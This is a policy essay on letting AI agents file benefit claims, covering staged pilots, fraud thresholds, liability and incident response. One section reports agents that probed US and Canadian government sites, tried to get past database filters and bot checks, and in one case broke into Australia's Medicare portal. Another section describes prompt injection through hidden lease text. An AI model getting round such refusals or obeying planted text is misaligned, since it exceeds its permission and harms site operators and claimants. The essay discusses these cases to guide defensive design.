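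Provisional payment means paying a claimant until the office has decided, and its cost depends on how common fraud is. Suppose the office pays everyone it has flagged $400 a week for four weeks. If 5% of claims are fraudulent, it pays $720,000 on 450 false claims to support 475 honest claimants, or about $1,500 per honest claimant. If 1% are fraudulent, it pays $144,000 on false claims to support 495 honest claimants, or about $290 each. Provisional payment therefore makes most sense where fraud is rare or the flag is only weak evidence of fraud. The office should warn claimants that they may have to repay the money if they turn out not to be entitled, so that an honest person doesn't face an unexpected debt.

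A claimant who loses should be able to appeal to a person who has the full file and the power to change the decision. Some US states allow only ten days to appeal from the date they mail a decision, according to Evermore, so a letter that takes five days to arrive uses up half that time. The US Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires a hearing before a state stops someone's welfare payments, but this legal minimum leaves gaps. In 2023 an appeal court ruled against four of the people MiDAS had accused, partly because their benefits had ended before the accusation (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* reproduces the ruling). They had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money.

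Appeals correct only the cases that people bring. EDD disqualified 3.4 million people. About 200,000 of them (6%) appealed, and the appeals board overturned EDD's decision in 78% of those cases. People with good cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 78% doesn't apply to everyone else. But when most appeals against one kind of decision succeed, the office should reopen similar cases itself, as Michigan eventually did.

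Publishing error rates by group would help outsiders find problems that the average hides. In Northern Ireland, for example, 744 of the 826 people who received an enquiry from HMRC (90%) were eligible, compared with about 60% elsewhere. Many people there fly out of a local airport, return through Dublin and cross the land border, so the travel data showed them leaving but never coming back. If HMRC had broken down its first few hundred results by region, it might have noticed the pattern within weeks.

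Few offices publish such figures. In October 2026 a British member of parliament asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many claims AI had referred for fraud investigation, and what the results were by protected characteristic, such as disability or race. The department replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly" and gave no breakdown (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That answer leaves open whether AI helps choose the claims that staff refer.

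An office should publish both the share of flagged claims that prove honest and the share of all honest claims that it flags, because the two can differ widely. At HMRC, 61% of flagged claims proved honest, but only a tiny share of all honest claims were flagged. An office also has to define its terms. EDD told California's legislature that it had found 705,000 claims ineligible, leaving out the 3.4 million it had disqualified on procedural grounds. Many offices don't record disability, so researchers could ask a random sample of claimants about it and keep the answers away from fraud investigators. The same survey could ask whether an agent or a relative had helped with the claim.

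## Launching in stages, watching for misuse and correcting errors

An office can estimate how often agents will make mistakes and how often its checks will catch fraud, but both rates may change once thousands of people use the service. It should therefore let agents in gradually and decide beforehand which results would make it stop.

Canada's government introduced its own assistant in stages. In the summer of 2025, the Canadian Digital Service (2025) tested AI Answers, which answers questions using government web pages, on a single page of Canada.ca. The trial lasted 19 days, with a break of more than two weeks. A second trial followed in October and November, according to the Canada.ca Experience Office (2025). Breaks like these give staff time to fix problems before more people run into them. But AI Answers only gives information, and the government runs it. An office that accepts claims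 from outside agents has to be more careful because its mistakes cost money.

### Four stages of a launch

Suppose a benefit office receives 100,000 claims a year and wants to let agents submit them. It could proceed like this:

1. The office sends made-up claims through a copy of its system that can't pay anyone. Some of the claims are honest, some imitate frauds from its own past cases, and some should fail for technical reasons, such as a withdrawn mandate. Staff know the right result for each one.
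2. It lets three named operators file up to 2,000 real claims over eight weeks. Each operator supplies a phone number that someone answers at any hour. Staff check every claim by hand before the first payment, and also record what the automatic checks alone would have decided, since nobody will be able to check every claim by hand later.
3. It compares these claims with ones that people filed themselves during the same weeks.
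4. If the results are good enough, it doubles the cap for the next eight weeks, and then doubles it again. Three doublings would take it to 16,000 claims in eight weeks, about its normal volume.

Made-up claims written by staff test only the frauds that staff can think of, so the office should ask outsiders to design some. It can later mix a few into the live queue, using its own bank accounts, to see whether busy reviewers still catch them.

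The comparison in the third stage can easily mislead, because people who choose to use an agent may be more confident with forms than other claimants or have more complicated cases. The office could instead find 4,000 claimants who are willing to use an agent and randomly assign half of them to use one. Suppose 4% of the claims people file themselves contain an error that changes the payment, compared with 6% of the claims agents file. With 2,000 claims in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points, so the agents are probably doing worse. With 200 claims in each group, the interval is about −2.3 to 6.3 points, and the office couldn't tell which group did better.

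A trial like this measures honest mistakes well but fraud badly, because few thieves will volunteer for it.

### Measures and stopping thresholds

The thresholds below are only examples. An office should base its own on its record with claims that people file themselves.

| Measure | Widen if | Stop if | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed fraud, as a share of claims checked by hand | Below 0.5% | Above 1.5% | Cases can take weeks to confirm |
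| False positives, as a share of honest claims | Below 3% | Above 6% | Honest people who give up may never count as honest |
| Median time to first payment | Below 14 days | Above 21 days | A few people may wait months without changing the median |
| Complaints per 1,000 claims | Below 10 | Above 25 | An agent may complain too readily, or never tell its user that something went wrong |
| Largest operator's share of agent-filed claims | Below 50% | Above 70% | One company may control several operators |

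If a result falls between the two thresholds, the office keeps the cap where it is and finds out why. The last measure is included because an office would struggle to suspend an operator that files most of its claims. If one operator files more than 70% of claims, the office can stop accepting new customers from that operator and leave the rest of the service open.

The office should set these numbers before the pilot starts, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result once the minister has announced a launch date. It should also name an official who can stop the service without calling a meeting first.

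Strict thresholds can cause false alarms. If chance alone pushes a measure over its limit in one week out of 20, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks is 64%. The official could therefore start with a pause of a day or two and extend it only if staff find a real problem.

Confirming fraud also takes time. If staff need six weeks to confirm a case, by the end of an eight-week pilot they will have final results only for claims from the first two weeks. The office should wait another six weeks before deciding whether to expand the pilot.

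### Why a small pilot can miss rare fraud

If a share p of claims is false, the chance that a pilot of n claims contains no false claim at all is:

(1 − p)^n

Suppose one claim in 1,000 is false. The last column assumes that staff recognise only half of the false claims they see.

| Claims in the pilot | Chance that none is false | Chance that staff find no fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 78% |
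| 2,000 | 14% | 37% |
| 6,000 | 0.2% | 5% |

A pilot of 2,000 claims would therefore have a better than one in three chance of finding no fraud. At full volume, the same rate means 100 false claims a year, or $400,000 if each is worth $4,000. The office might accept that loss, but it shouldn't rule it out because the pilot found no fraud.

The formula also assumes that fraud arrives at a steady rate, which is often untrue of organised fraud. A thief with 5,000 stolen identities has little reason to use them in a pilot that accepts 2,000 claims and checks each by hand, when he can wait until the office relaxes its checks. Even a large pilot that finds no fraud is therefore weak evidence about organised fraud. The office should keep checking a random sample by hand after every increase in the cap, and be ready to lower the cap again.

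### Mistakes by an honest person's agent

Agents can cause trouble even when their users are honest. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* warns that agents can overreach, get stuck in loops or take unintended steps, especially if their limits are unclear or they read untrusted content.

An agent that invents an answer may give the same one for thousands of people. Clerks make varied mistakes, but an update to one operator's software can put the same wrong entry on every claim it files that day. The repetition makes the mistake easier to find. If 22% of one operator's claims report no wages, compared with 6% of claims from similar people, staff should check the operator's software before suspecting its customers.

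Repeated submissions can also look like fraud. A claim's reference number prevents duplicates when one agent resends a form, but Ruth might ask her phone's assistant to report her new rent and forget that a charity's agent is already doing it. The two forms would have different reference numbers, and perhaps different rents. The office should match them by person, benefit and month, process neither until Ruth says which is right, and not treat the second as suspicious. An agent told to "get this approved" might appeal every refusal within seconds. The office can limit this by accepting one appeal per decision and adding any later messages to the same file.

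The third risk is hostile text, or prompt injection, which works because a language model processes both its user's instructions and other people's documents as text. For example, a dishonest landlord could send Ruth a lease with hidden wording that leads her agent to report a different rent. Ruth would have done nothing wrong and might never see the wording.

Models have become better at ignoring such text, but they still sometimes follow it. In a public contest whose results came out in early 2026, people managed to trick all 13 of the leading models tested, though fewer than one attempt in ten succeeded, and fewer than one in a hundred against the most resistant model. Newer models probably do better. But success rates per attempt can understate the danger, because an attacker can discard 99 texts that fail and put the hundredth on a page that thousands of agents read.

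A public body can't make other people's agents resist hostile text, but narrow mandates and confirmation by the claimant limit the damage. It should also keep text from strangers, such as public comments, off the pages where agents fill in forms. If it uses AI to summarise claims, a claimant could likewise hide text in an attachment to influence the summary, so the program that reads attachments should have no power to approve a payment.

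### Agents that probed government websites

In May and June 2026, AI agents tried to get around the security of government websites while looking for public statistics. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a report for the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes the incidents. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that holds civil rights data on schools. The requests included a crude, unsuccessful attempt to get past the filters on the site's database.

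The agents do not seem to have been told to hack anything. Their requests match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests how well agents find obscure facts online. The question is which of four southern states had the most school counsellors for each student reported as a victim of race-related bullying in 2017–18. Cable and colleagues inferred the task from the requests, without seeing the agents' instructions, but the match is close: of the more than 10,000 requests with a tag beginning with "oai", 99.6% used settings that fit the question.

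On 28 May and 9 June, agents also sent 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, apparently to find divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen contained attacks, which also seem to have failed. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI, although the methods resemble activity they had traced to the company. Officials in both countries found no sign of harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026).

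On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports no evidence that it reached personal information.

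The problem affects more than one company's models. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's finding that MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get past bot checks and register with the US Environmental Protection Agency during benchmark runs. The volunteer could not establish that any got past a bot check.

None of these agents was acting for a claimant, so the incidents don't show how often a benefit applicant's agent would do the same. But they show that an agent with a harmless task may treat a refusal as an obstacle to get around. An instruction to "get my claim approved" is that kind of task. When an office refuses a request, it should tell the agent what the person can do next. It should also test its website against agents that keep trying after a refusal.

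The incidents also expose weaknesses in how public bodies identify agents. Cable and colleagues found the school and archive requests in the records of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that the agents had used to fetch pages. The Department of Education may therefore have seen the archive's address, and blocking that address would have cut off the archive while the agents looked for another route. In another case, agents tried to register for an API key from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis with a disposable email address and the organisation name "OpenAI Research". Anyone can type that name, so an office has to contact the company before issuing a key.

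A better interface might have prevented some of this. An agent needs only eight numbers, two for each state, to answer the question about counsellors.

### Who answers for a false statement

An AI agent can't repay money or go to court, so the principal, the operator or both must answer for what it files. Existing rules for human helpers usually separate repayment from punishment. Under US food assistance rules, a household must generally repay benefits it received because its authorised representative gave wrong information. A US taxpayer owes any tax that a paid preparer leaves out, but the preparer can face a penalty for reckless or deliberately false entries. A British taxpayer also owes the missing tax, but can avoid a penalty for an agent's mistake by showing that he took reasonable care to prevent it.

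The same division would work for AI agents. Suppose Ruth pays €860 in rent, her agent reports €890, and the office pays her €30 a month too much for six months. These are some of the ways it could have happened:

| What happened | Who should repay the €180 | Who should face a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth told the agent to report €890 | Ruth | Ruth, and also the operator if it knew |
| The agent misread the lease and Ruth confirmed the figure | Ruth, unless the office waives honest overpayments | Usually nobody |
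| The agent confirmed the form itself, without showing it to Ruth | The operator | The operator, if it designed the agent to do this or ignored warnings |
| Hostile text in the lease changed the figure and Ruth missed it | Whoever wrote the text, if the office can find them, and otherwise Ruth | Whoever wrote the text, and the operator if it took no precautions |

Ruth should repay the money because she received it and was not entitled to it, though this may seem harsh after an honest mistake. She should keep every protection she would have had if she had filled in the form herself, including a waiver if repaying would leave her short of food. She should also be able to claim compensation from the software's operator if the operator was careless.

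There is a good argument for making operators bear more of the losses. Ruth can check one form, but only the operator can fix software that makes the same mistake on 10,000 forms. If claimants bore all the losses, a careless operator would have little reason to improve. But if operators had to repay every wrong claim, a charity that helps tenants for free might close its service, while a large company could treat the losses as a business expense. A public body could require operators to repay only losses from faults they knew about or should have found by testing. It should put this in the agreement that operators sign before they get a key.

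#### A ruling on agents' access to websites

Hacking law is a poor substitute for such an agreement. On 4 August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. It sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity, which sends back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

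The court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers under the main federal hacking law, and that Perplexity's assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It therefore lifted an order that had kept the assistant off Amazon's site, and in September it left that ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

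The ruling is narrow. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the outcome might differ for an agent that contacts a website from its operator's own servers. The ruling also leaves Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the judges as saying they did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. The judges were not asked who is responsible for a false statement on a form.

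A public body in the states the court covers would now find it hard to use the federal hacking law against a company whose agent works in a claimant's own browser. It could still forbid agents in its terms of use, but it would have to enforce those terms mainly against claimants. That would be a bad way to control a software company, because it could punish a claimant, such as a blind person using an agent, for what the company's software did.

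The law is also hard to apply when an agent breaks into a system without being told to. The US offence requires intentional access, and Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a general view that prosecutors are unlikely to succeed where no human decided to break in. Australia's prime minister ordered urgent advice on whether the Medicare incident involved an offence, and his government plans AI safety legislation in 2027.

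### Responding to an incident

Suppose staff at the housing office notice on a Monday that many claims from Example Ltd report no wages for people who have jobs. An update on Friday had made the company's agent enter zero whenever it couldn't find a figure. Example Ltd has filed 1,200 claims since then, and 300 of them report no wages. The office could respond in this order:

1. It suspends Example Ltd's key. Other operators, the website and the counter stay open. Claimants who were about to use the agent get extra time, and the office treats their claims as if they had arrived on the day of the suspension.
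2. It suspends the mandates that name Example Ltd, so the agent can't act on them through another route. It cancels a mandate for good only if someone misused it or the claimant asks. People who have given the agent their passwords need a warning to change them.
3. It holds only the doubtful money. For the 300 claims with no wages, it pays what would be due on the employer's figures and holds the rest. It pays the other 900 as usual.
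4. It traces affected claims through the request log, starting well before Friday in case the fault is older. The log should record the version of the agent's software, so that staff can find every claim the faulty version touched. If the cause is fraud, they also search other operators' claims for the same addresses, phones and bank accounts.
5. It tells the people affected what happened, what it has changed and whether they need to do anything. It writes to an address the agent can't reach. If a thief has used someone's identity, the office contacts the real person through details that predate the claim. It also warns other public bodies that accept claims from Example Ltd.
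6. It corrects the claims itself, without waiting for 300 people to appeal, and removes any fraud markers it placed on honest claimants.
7. It lets Example Ltd return once the new version has passed the tests with made-up claims, at first with a low cap.

The office should practise all this, including the suspension, before the launch. If a single switch turned off every operator at once, managers would have to choose between leaving a faulty agent running and closing the service. RIA's principles for Aruait similarly require that people can withdraw an agent's permissions, block further actions under them and correct errors.

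Good logs also make tracing much cheaper. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for unintended agent activity. An office that records the operator and mandate with every request could find the affected claims with a single search.

The Australian incident shows how much time bad communication can waste. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, but OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, which runs the portal, until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Information Age reports that staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Most of the delay was OpenAI's, but the agency could have saved almost a day and a half with an inbox monitored around the clock. A public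 body and each operator should exchange emergency contacts when they sign their agreement, and test them a few times a year.

### Keeping a human channel open in a surge

A recession could fill an office's phone lines just when it needs them to handle an incident. Suppose the office receives 5,000 claims a week, and one claimant in ten needs 20 minutes with a member of staff. That takes about 167 hours a week, or six people who each spend 30 hours with claimants. If claims rose thirtyfold, as US unemployment claims did in 2020, the office would need 167 people. Even if AI agents answered half of the questions, it would need about 83.

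No office can hire and train that many people in a month. But an office can train staff from other departments in advance to do simple tasks, such as checking an identity document, and save its experienced staff for difficult problems. It should first help people whose payments have stopped and people who can't use the website or an agent. Everyone else can ask for a callback and keep their place in the queue.

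AI agents can make phone calls too. If thousands of them ring every morning to ask about claims, people without an agent may never get through. The office could allow each claimant one place in the queue, whoever makes the call, and ring back on the number it has on file. It shouldn't hang up just because a voice is artificial, since some disabled people use one to speak.

The stopping thresholds also have to work in a recession. If the office closes the agent service whenever claims triple, it will close it just as many people lose their jobs, and they will all turn to the phone line. When claims rise suddenly, the office should add staff and random checks, but it should base the decision to stop on rates of fraud and error. If the office can't keep up, it can still record the date of each claim, pay the current week to people who pass the basic checks, and leave the backdated weeks until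 later.
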